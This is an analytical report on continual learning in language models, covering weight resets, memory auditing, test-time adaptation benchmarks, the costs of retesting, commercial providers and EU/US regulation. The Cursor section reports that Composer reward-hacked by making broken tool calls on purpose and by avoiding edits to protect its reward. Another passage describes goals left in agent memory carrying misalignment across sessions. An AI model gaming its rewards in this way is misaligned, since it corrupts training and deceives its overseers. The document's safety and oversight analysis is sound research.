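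The reply is convincing for a file of a few pages, but for larger memories it depends on who does the reading. If an agent keeps a 50-word note from each of 4,000 interactions, a person would need about 13 hours to read that one agent's 200,000 words. Notes that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination, as in the severance case, and 4,000 notes make about eight million pairs. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that evaluators could build an artificial memory of the right size before release, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form over months of real use.

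Software can read memories faster than people can, but it makes many mistakes. *ConMem* (2026) describes a method that decides which memories to store by trying each out on imagined future conversations. On 1,079 candidate memories, it reached a macro-F1 score of 65.31%, clearly better than existing methods. This score averages over categories and penalizes both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor checks what the agent has just retrieved, before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of violations, but many of its alarms were false. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) reports that a goal left in memory could still influence a later agent after 100 unrelated sessions. Screening the notes reduced such effects but did not eliminate them, and files could also carry the goal when the memory was gone.

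Reading a system's notes also works less well once the system has rewritten them many times. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing makes stored knowledge less accurate, and proposes checking it regularly against a log that the system can't alter. Without such a log, an engineer who finds a doubtful note has nothing to compare it with. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that passing exchanges can become "silently authoritative" when an agent later treats them as established knowledge, and recommends separate controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting memories.

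Deletion also cannot undo anything that has already left the system. If an agent emails one patient's history to another patient, deleting the note prevents a repeat with the next patient but does not recall the email.

Limiting what an agent can retrieve from memory may prevent more violations than reading everything it has stored. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiments, agents with short-term memory kept a fairly low violation rate however much history had passed, even though no one inspected the memory. The researchers point out that wider retrieval and more summarizing make an agent more useful but also raise the risk. A provider could test θ together with snapshots of realistic memories, limit the size and age of the memories it keeps, and delete the rest. The agent would then forget older work.

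## How much performance a reset gives up

A reset lowers performance on the next task only if something the model learned in the last one could have helped. To measure the loss, one can compare the system's performance on the next task when it starts from its adapted weights θ' with its performance when it starts from θ, the base weights the developer released. A reset can also improve performance, because adapted weights sometimes do worse on new tasks than the base weights.

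### Work that passes nothing on

Suppose a model adapts to one hard mathematical problem for an hour and finds a proof. The user wants the proof, which remains after the reset, and other people can check it without the model. The adapted weights have no further use unless someone poses a similar problem.

Many published gains from test-time training were measured with a reset after each task, so a provider that resets gives up none of those gains. Wang and colleagues' coding agent fixed more bugs with updates than without, even though the system discarded the adapter after every bug. Each of Akyürek and colleagues' visual puzzles had its own rule, so weights adapted to one puzzle might not have helped with the next.

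*Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (2025), in the Journal of Machine Learning Research, tests a model that carries its weights from one frame of a video to the next. At each frame, the model trains on that frame and the few before it. This beat a fixed model at tasks such as outlining the objects in a scene. It also beat training on every frame of the video in no particular order, even though that used more data. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, while a frame from several minutes earlier may show a different street. If an episode is one video, resetting after each episode keeps the whole benefit, because the weights carry over only between frames of the same video.

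The difficult cases are those in which separate episodes resemble each other, like a month of bugs in one company's software.

### Periodic resets against endless adaptation

The longest tests of these questions use image classifiers, which researchers can run on millions of pictures. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) compared methods that adapt a classifier without labeled pictures. After each batch of pictures, most of these methods take a gradient step that makes the classifier more confident in the answers it just gave. If most answers are right, this helps the classifier cope with new conditions such as fog. But the step also strengthens the wrong answers, and after long use the classifier may put every picture into a few classes.

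Press and colleagues built a test ten times longer than the usual one, with 7.5 million images in each run. Every image has two kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, and one slowly fades while the other grows. They chose the strengths of the damage so that the unadapted classifier's accuracy stays constant throughout a run. A method whose accuracy falls below that level has made the model worse.

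The paper's own method, RDumb, runs an existing adaptation method, ETA, and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. With 64 images per step, a run has about 117 resets. The table gives accuracy for one network design, first averaged over five test sets and then on the long test at medium difficulty.

| Method | What it keeps | Five test sets | Long test, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 20.5% | 17.3% |
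| Recomputing the scaling statistics for each batch | Nothing | 28.9% | 27.9% |
| Tent | All updates | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| ETA | All updates | 25.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | All updates, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights | 35.5% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | Up to 1,000 steps of updates | 37.9% | 38.9% |

ETA and RDumb train on the same loss, so the gap between 1.1% and 38.9% comes almost entirely from the resets. The same two methods scored 43.8% and 46.5% on one of the shorter, older tests, where ETA's later failure was not apparent. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted.

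The second row of the table also gives a rough idea of how much keeping updates helps. That method carries nothing from one batch of 64 pictures to the next, as if it reset after every batch, and it scores 9 points lower than RDumb. However, it takes no gradient steps, so the 9-point gap includes the benefit of training as well as the benefit of keeping the results for a while.

On the hardest version of the long test, EATA did better than RDumb with four of nine network designs. With one of them, RDumb scored 8.0%, slightly below the unadapted network's 9.3%.

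These findings apply only partly to language models. The classifiers trained on their own guesses, whereas a coding assistant that trains on a repository's files learns from text that someone else wrote. An agent that trains on its own notes is closer to the classifiers.

### Resetting too often

After a reset, the model has to adapt again, and until it has done so it performs below its best. Suppose the adaptation takes w steps, the model falls short by d points on average during those steps, and the provider resets every T steps. The resets then lower average accuracy by about

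d × w/T

Press and colleagues found that ETA reached its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 200 steps. If accuracy were, for illustration, an average of 10 points below that best during those steps, resetting every 1,000 steps would lower average accuracy by 2 points, and resetting every 20,000 steps would lower it by 0.1. Longer intervals reduce this loss but give errors more time to build up.

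They also measured accuracy at different reset intervals, on kinds of damage they had set aside for this. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 44.4% at 250, 46.0% at 500, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000. Doubling the interval from 125 to 250 steps halved the shortfall from the best result, from 4.6 to 2.3 points, as the formula predicts. At 125 steps the classifier never had time to finish adapting. Between 1,000 and 2,000 steps the interval hardly mattered.

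*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Mean accuracy was 7.66% with resets every 1,000 steps, 35.86% with resets every 20,000 steps, and 38.32% with a method that chooses when to reset. The paper's other results do not support the conclusion that frequent resets ruin a model, though these numbers alone suggest it.

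Their method monitors how strongly the classifier's answers concentrate on a few classes. For each batch it averages the raw scores, turns them into a probability p for each class, and computes

C = Σ p log p

C is zero if all the probability falls on one class, and about −6.9 if it spreads evenly over 1,000 classes. The system resets when C rises above its running average, which is a sign that the classifier is starting to collapse. Because errors of this kind begin in the layers nearest the output, it restores only those layers. They make up at least half of the model's layers, and more when C is further above its average. An extra term in the loss pulls important weights back towards the values they had before the reset.

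All three figures are for this method, though the first two come from using a fixed interval instead of the monitor. Lim and colleagues also tested plain resets of the whole model on the same pictures, with the same underlying adaptation method, ROID.

| Policy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| ROID without periodic resets | 33.91% |
| ROID with a plain full reset every 1,000 steps | 34.46% |
| Lim and colleagues' method, fixed interval of 1,000 steps | 7.66% |
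| The same, 10,000 steps | 35.11% |
| The same, 20,000 steps | 35.86% |
| The same, 50,000 steps | 34.77% |
| The same, with the monitor choosing the moment | 38.32% |

Plain resets every 1,000 steps did slightly better than no periodic resets, so resetting that often is not harmful in itself. The collapse to 7.66%, below the roughly 17% of a classifier that never adapts, must come from combining a short interval with the other parts of the method. The cause may be the term that pulls weights back towards earlier values, since a short interval gives it few good earlier values to use, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

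The baseline of 33.91% is also unusually strong, because ROID mixes some of the original weights back into the model as it runs. With ETA, which doesn't do this, plain resets raised the average over all the long runs from 20.86% to 32.89%. With ROID, the average rose only from 34.28% to 35.05%. Resets lowered ROID's average by less than half a point on the easy and medium runs, where it was stable anyway, and raised it by about 3 points on the hard ones.

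With the other components switched off, the monitor and the partial reset scored 37.26%, 2.8 points better than plain resets. Lim and colleagues attribute part of the difference to what happens around each reset. On the hard runs with ETA, about 60% of RDumb's resets improved accuracy over the next ten batches, by 4.3 points on average, and about 40% lowered it, by 11.6 points. After a harmful reset, the classifier took 214 batches on average to recover. With their own method, harmful resets lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches.

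A provider that resets for safety could not adopt this method as it is, though. Up to half of the layers keep their adapted weights, so the model may never return to the θ that testers examined. The length of an episode would also depend on the model's own outputs, so testers would have to allow for the longest possible episode. The monitor detects when a classifier gives everything the same few labels, so it could miss a language model that had begun to comply with dangerous requests but still gave varied answers.

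### When old conditions return

Lim and colleagues also ran two tests in which the same four conditions repeated 20 times. One used photographs with three kinds of noise or altered contrast, and the other used clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches. If each round of four conditions counts as one episode, a system that reset before every round would get its first-round score each time. The gap between that score and the average over all 20 rounds is an estimate of how much performance a per-episode reset would give up.

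| Method | Damaged photographs: first visit | Average of 20 | Artwork: first visit | Average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 30.6% | 35.9% | 41.2% | 37.2% |
| ROID | 35.3% | 38.0% | 46.0% | 46.2% |
| Lim and colleagues' method | 35.7% | 41.6% | 46.1% | 46.5% |

On the damaged photographs, resetting before every visit would lose between 2.6 and 5.9 points. On the artwork, it would lose almost nothing with two of the methods and gain 4 points with ETA. Whether carrying weights over helps therefore depends on the stability of the adaptation method as well as on whether tasks repeat. Repeating the same four conditions 20 times also favours persistent adaptation about as much as a test can.

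These methods change only about 53,000 of the classifier's 25.5 million weights. Updating only a small part of the model, as an adapter does, evidently does not prevent collapse.

Another approach lets a model continue learning indefinitely but keeps a copy of the original as a fixed reference. In teacher–student adaptation, one copy of the model (the student) trains on the predictions of another (the teacher). The teacher usually follows the student slowly. After each step, its weights become 0.999 of their old values plus 0.001 of the student's. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that the teacher drifts away from the original model over time. After n steps, the original weights θ directly contribute a share of 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The student's errors enter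 the teacher, the teacher's worse predictions then train the student, and both decline.

Sójka and colleagues froze the teacher. They compared frozen and moving teachers under two training losses, without any other safeguards. On the long test from the RDumb study, students with moving teachers ended at 1.6% and 5.8% accuracy, well below the unadapted classifier's 16.8%, while students with frozen teachers reached 27.2% and 31.8%. On an ordinary, short test the two kinds of teacher were almost equal, and the moving one was 0.1 points better with one of the losses. In another experiment, a teacher that moved ten times more slowly did better than a frozen one over 20 repetitions of a test but much worse over 100.

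A model can learn for a long time without collapsing if it keeps a fixed point of reference. The student's weights still drift away from θ, however, so a frozen teacher does not keep safety tests from becoming outdated. RDumb, the simpler policy, averaged about 33% on the long test in Press and colleagues' experiments, so it also gives up little accuracy in this setting. The two studies used different set-ups, though, so their results cannot be compared closely.

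### Moving what a language model has learned before clearing it

Research on language models offers a way to reset part of a model without losing what that part has learned. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but cannot form new ones. Its method alternates between "wake" periods, when the model takes in new material, and "sleep" periods, when it takes in little or nothing new and reorganizes what it already has.

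The model contains a chain of blocks that update at different rates. In one example, a fast block changes every 1,000 steps and the next one every 10,000. Before the fast block changes, the system saves its knowledge in three stages.

1. It computes the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block and trains only these, so that the model with the update gives the same outputs as the model without it.
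3. It applies the update, switches on the new weights in the slower block, and clears the small additions that earlier sleep periods had made to the fast block.

The reset comes last, after the slower weights have taken over the knowledge. In the example, ten such transfers take place before the slower block makes its own update. In a further stage, called "dreaming", the model writes practice texts for itself. The system uses the texts' gradients to help pick the most useful ones, adds a few at random, and rewards the model for texts that improve a copy of itself trained on them.

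One experiment resembles a provider's choice between keeping and clearing what a model learns from each task. Models learned to translate two languages absent from their training, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context alone mostly fell back to its ability before the lessons. A model with three rounds of consolidation translated almost as well as when it learned each language separately. An ordinarily fine-tuned model lost so much ability in at least one language that it did worse there than the context-only model.

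In another experiment, Behrouz and colleagues gave models text passages and then asked questions about the passages without showing them again. The table gives the share of correct answers after one passage and after a series of 200.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Full sleep method with four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
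| Sleep method without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain came from dreaming. Without it, the transfer into slower weights, which makes the reset harmless, added only about 4 points. The reliance on dreaming matters for safety because Shao and colleagues found that models scored lower on safety when they trained on data they had generated. Behrouz and colleagues tested translation, recall, factual questions, puzzles and mathematics, so a developer would also have to test refusals. On three sets of competition problems, the method improved an open model with 8 billion weights by 0.9 to 5.4 points.

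The partial reset does not restore the version that testers examined, since the slower blocks have changed. But the provider could test the new version between the second and third stages, before it is in use, and reject it. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication that covered the work after Google presented it on 27 October 2026, notes that a false fact is easy to correct while it is still in the fast weights but hard to remove once the slow ones have absorbed it. It also notes that Google has announced no product, that nobody outside the team has replicated the results, and that no one has reported how much computing a sleep period takes. A provider would need that figure to judge whether sleep takes less computing than adapting again after every reset.

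### Learning that transfers to new problems

In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) give the clearest measurement of what a language model could carry over between tasks. They froze two models with about 7 billion weights each and let them learn only a set of numbers added to each layer's output. Each model has 28 layers with 3,584 of these numbers per layer, or 100,352 in all, which is about 76,000 times fewer than its weights.

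The models trained on 500 mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers. For each problem, a model wrote several solutions, and the most common answer was presumed correct. Solutions that agreed with it earned a reward of +1 and the others −1, and reinforcement learning adjusted the added numbers for 200 steps. Vakada and colleagues then froze these numbers and tested the models on 4,500 other problems from the same collection.

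| Model | 500 practice problems, before | After | 4,500 new problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model (Qwen2.5-7B) | 45.9% | 76.67% | 46.3% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 56.0% | 79.50% | 52.5% | 75.4% |

If the provider had reset the general model after the 500 practice problems, the model would have answered about 25 fewer of every 100 later problems correctly. About four-fifths of its gain from practice carried over to the new problems, as did nearly all of the mathematics model's gain.

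The loss is smaller than it looks for three reasons. First, the new problems come from the same collection as the practice problems, so the gain on them is transfer to closely related work. Second, a provider could get some of the benefit without changing any weights. On the 500 practice problems, taking the untrained general model's most common answer to each problem scored 73.4%, only 3.3 points below training. The same method scored 65.5% with the mathematics model, 14 points below training. This voting requires several solutions to every problem, though, so it takes more computing each time. Third, the improvement may come less from new mathematical ability than from more reliable use of what the model already knew, as in Fan and colleagues' study, where the gains came mostly from finishing answers.

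Keeping the updated weights would also keep the mistakes they learned. Vakada and colleagues report on their project page that the most common of 64 answers was correct for 79.7% of the problems. For the remaining fifth, a reward based on that vote would train the model toward a wrong answer.

The added numbers stay the same once training ends, so testers could examine the model with them attached as one fixed version. The provider adapts and tests the model once, then uses it for as long as the work stays similar. If the work changes, the provider must either return to the base model or adapt and test again.

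### The cost of adapting again and the cost of testing again

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much compute each test takes and how often the provider needs a new one. In an invented example, a customer has 100 related tasks, adapting to each task takes 10 GPU-minutes (one graphics processor working for ten minutes), and each safety test takes 500.

If the provider resets after every task, it adapts 100 times, which takes 100 × 10 = 1,000 GPU-minutes. If it adapts once, tests the result and keeps it for all 100 tasks, it uses 10 GPU-minutes to adapt and 500 to test, or 510 in total. If the tasks change halfway and it has to adapt and test again, the total is 1,020, slightly more than with resets. Learning after every task and testing each new version would take 100 × 510 = 51,000.

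In general, let a be the cost of adapting and S the cost of a test. An adapted version that serves n tasks costs (a + S)/n per task, and a reset policy costs a. Keeping the version is cheaper when

n > (a + S)/a

which is 51 tasks with these numbers.

| Tasks that each tested version serves | GPU-minutes per task if kept | GPU-minutes per task with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 10 |
| 10 | 51 | 10 |
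| 51 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 10 |

Resets are more favourable when adaptation takes less compute. Vakada and colleagues report that training only the added numbers took 16 to 18.5 times fewer GPU-hours than training the whole model. If the adaptation in the example needed 16 times less compute, each adaptation would take 0.625 GPU-minutes, and a tested version would have to serve about 800 tasks to make up for the compute used to adapt and test it. More thorough safety tests also raise this threshold. With a test of 5,000 GPU-minutes and the original adaptation time, it would be 501 tasks.

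The example leaves out the compute for a test that resets still require. Testers have to examine the base model together with its update rule to support a safety claim about what happens inside an episode. If that also took 500 GPU-minutes, all counted toward this customer, the reset policy would use 1,500 GPU-minutes, more than two rounds of adapting and testing. But one such test covers every customer who uses the same model and update rule, so it adds very little compute per task for a large provider. A separate adapted version for each of 1,000 customers would need 1,000 tests.

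GPU-minutes also leave out people's time. If a customer's assistant resets, the customer waits through the adaptation 100 times unless the system can do it in the background, and that delay may matter more to them than the computing bill. But safety tests take people's time too. Human experts do part of the testing by looking for ways around a model's refusals, and their time does not get cheaper when processors do.

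## Commercial and legal pressures on developers

Companies that run AI models also have to consider what customers will pay for and what the law requires. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, keeps what its model learns. It retrains its Composer model on how people use it and can release a new version every five hours.

### Cursor's training loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Cursor's training method on the company's website. Developers usually train coding models by reinforcement learning in simulated environments, where software imitates the computer on which the model will work. Simulating the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder, so Cursor trains its model on interactions with real users.

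1. Software in the user's editor records how people respond to the model's work.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training program works out from the rewards how to change all of the model's weights, and changes them.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant losses.
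5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

The cycle is short so that the data come from the model being trained or a very similar version. Training on data from older versions would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The signal is also noisy, so each step needs a lot of data.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With the improved version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are Cursor's own figures, and its post doesn't give the number of users or the length of the comparison.

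Composer also learned to collect rewards without doing the work, known as reward hacking. Cursor originally threw out training examples with incorrect tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

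Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. This is plausible for faults that annoy users, but less so for failures to refuse, because a user who gets help with a request the model should have refused has no reason to complain. The post does not mention tests of refusals.

Cursor's method differs from test-time training because Composer's weights do not change during a session, so a per-episode reset would have nothing to discard. Cursor combines many people's work into one shared update, and Composer answers with a version that has passed the company's tests. But that version keeps changing, whereas a model that resets returns to the same θ every time.

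At its fastest pace of one release every five hours, Cursor would ship about 1,750 versions a year. If an outside auditor spent three weeks on one version, Cursor would release about 100 more in that time. In the earlier invented example, a model's refusal rate fell from 99% to 94% over 50 updates, in steps too small to detect. At Cursor's pace, 50 updates would take about ten days.

### Companies that sell continual training

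Trajectory, a startup, sells a similar service to businesses in other fields. According to UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round*, a client connects an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to its own application and collects feedback on the results, which Trajectory uses to retrain the model. One client, Decagon, makes customer-service assistants. According to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026), the system analyzes conversations that the assistant had to pass to a person and uses them to prevent similar failures.

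Trajectory's models are currently retrained every week, MediaPost reports, but the company wants to update them every hour or after every interaction. Some feedback arrives after the model that produced the answer has already changed, and AI Engineer reports that the company is researching how to learn from this late feedback. Cursor tries to avoid the problem by keeping its retraining cycle short.

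According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory's founders say their approach is safer than letting AI systems improve themselves, because people stay in control of the training. That is believable for weekly updates. If the model changed after every customer conversation, people could still choose the reward and the limits, but nobody could review each new version before it answered the next customer.

Engram (2026) announced $98 million in funding in June, along with a partnership in which Microsoft is testing its models inside Microsoft 365. Engram trains a separate model for each team on that team's documents and conversations, mostly using adapters. The founders explain their reasons in *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, an Engram investor. They expect people to generate tens of millions of tokens a day soon, which would make searching and rereading everything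 expensive and confusing for a model. They would still leave some knowledge in files, and they think the hard part is choosing what to put in the weights.

The data company Snowflake also sells a service, described in *Cortex Training*, that lets businesses train open-weight models on their own data and on logs of their agents' work. Devotion AI Labs leaves the large model unchanged and adds a second model that learns how a client's organization works and rewrites prompts before they reach the large one, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026). Resetting the large model would not erase what the second model has learned, and testing the large model alone would not show how the two behave together.

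The leading developers still seem to rely on frozen weights and stored notes. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and no frontier developer appears to have announced one by December 2026. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes ChatGPT as remembering details about its users and Claude Code as taking notes on their preferences. Meta's Muse Wonder models, released in October 2026, have an Active Memory feature that stores important information about a user and retrieves it in later conversations (News, *Meta launches new AI models to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). This sounds like external memory, although Meta may not have published how it works.

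Anthropic's forecasts about continual learning are hard to judge because it is unclear whether the term requires a model's weights to change. Transformer quoted Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, and chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the problem was less difficult than it seemed. Douglas may have been right if good notes count as continual learning, but there is no public sign of a frontier product that learns by changing its weights.

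### Why companies want to keep what a model learns

The most obvious commercial reason to let a deployed model keep learning is that customers dislike repeating themselves. A coding agent may have to relearn a company's software each morning, for example. Rafael Rafailov of the AI company Thinking Machines told VentureBeat that for today's models "every day is their first day of the job". Relearning also uses tokens, which businesses pay for. Engram claims that its trained models match or beat frontier models with up to 100 times fewer tokens, though it has an obvious interest in the comparison.

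Samuel Knoche expects the strongest demand for continually trained models to come from large companies. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, he imagines a company paying for a checkpoint that a provider keeps training on the company's code, internal documents, public Slack messages and industry news. The model might contain more knowledge about the company than any one employee has. Since companies already pay senior engineers more than $200,000 a year, he thinks such a service could be worth its price.

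A custom checkpoint would also make it harder for the customer to switch providers. The customer can easily move plain-text notes to another provider's model, but an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. If the provider keeps the weights, a customer who leaves loses what the adapter learned and has to pay someone to teach a new model from the original records. This gives providers a reason to prefer updating weights even where notes would work as well.

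The advantage would be smaller if the customer trained an open model and kept the weights. It would also shrink over time, because a new base model makes the old adapter useless. Dan Biderman, Engram's chief executive, thinks frontier models will eventually master many of the specialized tasks his company trains for now. In Sequoia Capital's interview, he estimates that adapting early gives a lead of three to six months. A provider that releases a better base model every few months may therefore gain less from custom weights than Knoche's comparison with an engineer's salary suggests.

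Open models also put pressure on developers that would rather reset. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that once continual learning is widespread, someone will release open-source agents with no limit on how far they can drift. If these agents were much more capable than agents with limited updates, companies with closed models might drop their own limits to keep up. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* similarly warns that agents that learn only through text "might be outcompeted".

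That argument depends on the size of the capability gap, which nobody has measured for language-model agents in commercial use. The small gains Cursor reports don't show how large the gap is, because they come from shared updates to a model that was already good at the work.

### What separate weights cost

Serving many users from one set of weights is cheap because a processor can batch their requests. It loads the weights once, stacks the numbers that represent each user's text, and multiplies the whole stack by the same matrices. If every user has different weights, the processor has to load and multiply by a different set for each one. Knoche expects this loss of batching to affect any method that updates the weights for individual users. He thinks models with frozen weights will remain dominant for ordinary chat.

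The extra work depends on how much of the model changes. Knoche compares two designs by Google researchers. Titans updates only an added memory network, but it must also store a running record of recent updates that is as large as that network. Hope can change almost all its weights in every session, which makes it even harder to serve.

A model with 8 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, occupies 16 gigabytes if 1,000 customers share it and 16 terabytes if each customer has a full copy. A rank-8 adapter, at about 1/256 of the model's size, would occupy about 62 megabytes per customer even if it covered the whole model, or 62 gigabytes for all 1,000. Adapters also keep much of the benefit of batching, because all requests can still pass through the frozen base model together, as in Wang and colleagues' system.

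Storage is a smaller problem than testing. If the provider updated every customer's adapter once a week, it would create 52,000 versions a year. At 500 GPU-minutes per safety test, as assumed earlier, testing them all would keep about 50 GPUs busy all year, which a large company could afford. But if a human expert also spent one working day on each version, trying to get around its refusals, the provider would need more than 200 experts. It would probably have experts test only a sample, or rely on automatic tests alone.

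Resetting the weights after each episode removes the need to store and test these versions, but it does not restore batching, because users still have different weights while their episodes run. A provider concerned mainly with serving costs would therefore do better not to change the weights at all.

Knoche suggests that giving a single agent its own weights for the length of a task might be justified when the task takes several days, because today's methods of summarizing a long context lose so much information. If so, the commercial case for resetting would be strongest for very long episodes, which are also the hardest to test.

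Some customers also value a model that stays the same. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the industry relies on "static weights to build trust". A model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users, which he considers a security and consistency problem. A bank that has checked an assistant's answers against its own rules would have to repeat those checks each time the assistant changed.

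These costs help explain the forecast in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, which considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates to the public. It expects developers to keep such agents mostly inside the company, give a few trusted partners access for hard research problems, and release frequent snapshots to the public as fast as they can test them thoroughly. The forecast assumes that open-source rivals don't force developers to release the agents themselves and that regulators don't object to a wide gap between internal and public models. The paper expresses uncertainty about how likely this outcome is.

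### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act directly addresses systems that learn after release, but only high-risk ones. These are systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A general coding assistant like Cursor's is normally not high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

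Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Examples are an agent that trains on its own notes and a recruitment tool that learns from decisions it helped to make. Resetting the weights after each task breaks such a loop between tasks, if no notes carry the bias over, but does not break a loop within a task.

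Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

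Providers still have some time to prepare because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### Medical devices in the United States

US law has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

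The FDA's guidance on these plans, finalized in December 2024, asks manufacturers to describe the intended changes, to explain how they will develop, test and introduce them, and to assess the benefits and risks. For software that looks for strokes on brain scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner, provided that the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of scans. The guidance covers both automatic and manual changes, whether they apply to every device or differ between hospitals.

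Section 515C also guards against gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they may compare theirs only with the version the FDA cleared before those changes. The tested original stays the reference point, as it does for a provider that resets to θ.

### Does a change that lasts an hour count?

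Neither law sets a minimum time for which a change has to last. Read literally, the European definition covers any change after release, so a change to the weights that is reversed within an hour would qualify if the provider hadn't planned for it and it harmed compliance. Restoring the weights also doesn't undo decisions the model has already influenced. If a recruitment tool rejects an applicant because of what it learned that morning, restoring θ later does not reverse the rejection.

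A provider could answer that the system it put on the market includes the update rule and the reset as well as θ, so the system is not modified until the provider changes θ or the rule. This seems the better reading, but only if the provider had the whole procedure assessed. A provider that tested θ alone and later switched on test-time training would have made a change not foreseen in its assessment, even if it reset the weights after every task.

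It is unclear whether a model that forgets everything at the end of each episode "continues to learn" in the sense of Articles 15 and 43 of the EU AI Act. The safest course for the provider is to assume that it does, and to document the update rule, the longest permitted episode and the test results for adapted weights. This is easier with resets because each episode starts from a known point. For a model that never resets, the provider has to describe where months of learning may lead, which evaluators find difficult to predict. The exceptions for planned changes therefore favour resets, or occasional tested updates, over open-ended learning.

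### Rules about models, and who is liable

Wilf-Townsend cites the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as laws that decide which models to regulate by how much computing power went into training them. Computing power is a rough measure of a model's ability, and he argues that it would become a worse one if models gained abilities from use. A model released below the threshold might, a year later, do things that legislators meant to cover. Rules aimed at companies and their practices would have a related weakness, because they mostly govern what a developer does before release.

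Wilf-Townsend's main concern about liability is that control of a model may pass to people who know less about its risks. In his example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent then uses it for so long that it changes and begins to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change, but didn't intend it and may have had no way to detect it. The developer understands such risks best, but no longer controls the model. The software company is somewhere in between, and Wilf-Townsend does not settle which of the three should be liable.

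A per-episode reset would make a discrimination case simpler. Changes from the agent's use could not build up in the weights, so discrimination that appeared month after month would have to come from the original model, the software company's changes, the update rule or stored notes. The developer or the software company controls the first three. A developer that resets would have a clearer record to show a court, but it could no longer argue that the customer's use changed the model.

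Wilf-Townsend expects that, without resets, there will be pressure to monitor models continuously, perhaps each customer's copy separately, or to make rules on how developers allow their models to change. Monitoring every copy would raise privacy concerns, because regulators or developers would be watching a model that had learned from one customer's work. He also acknowledges that continual learning may never arrive or may prove harmless.
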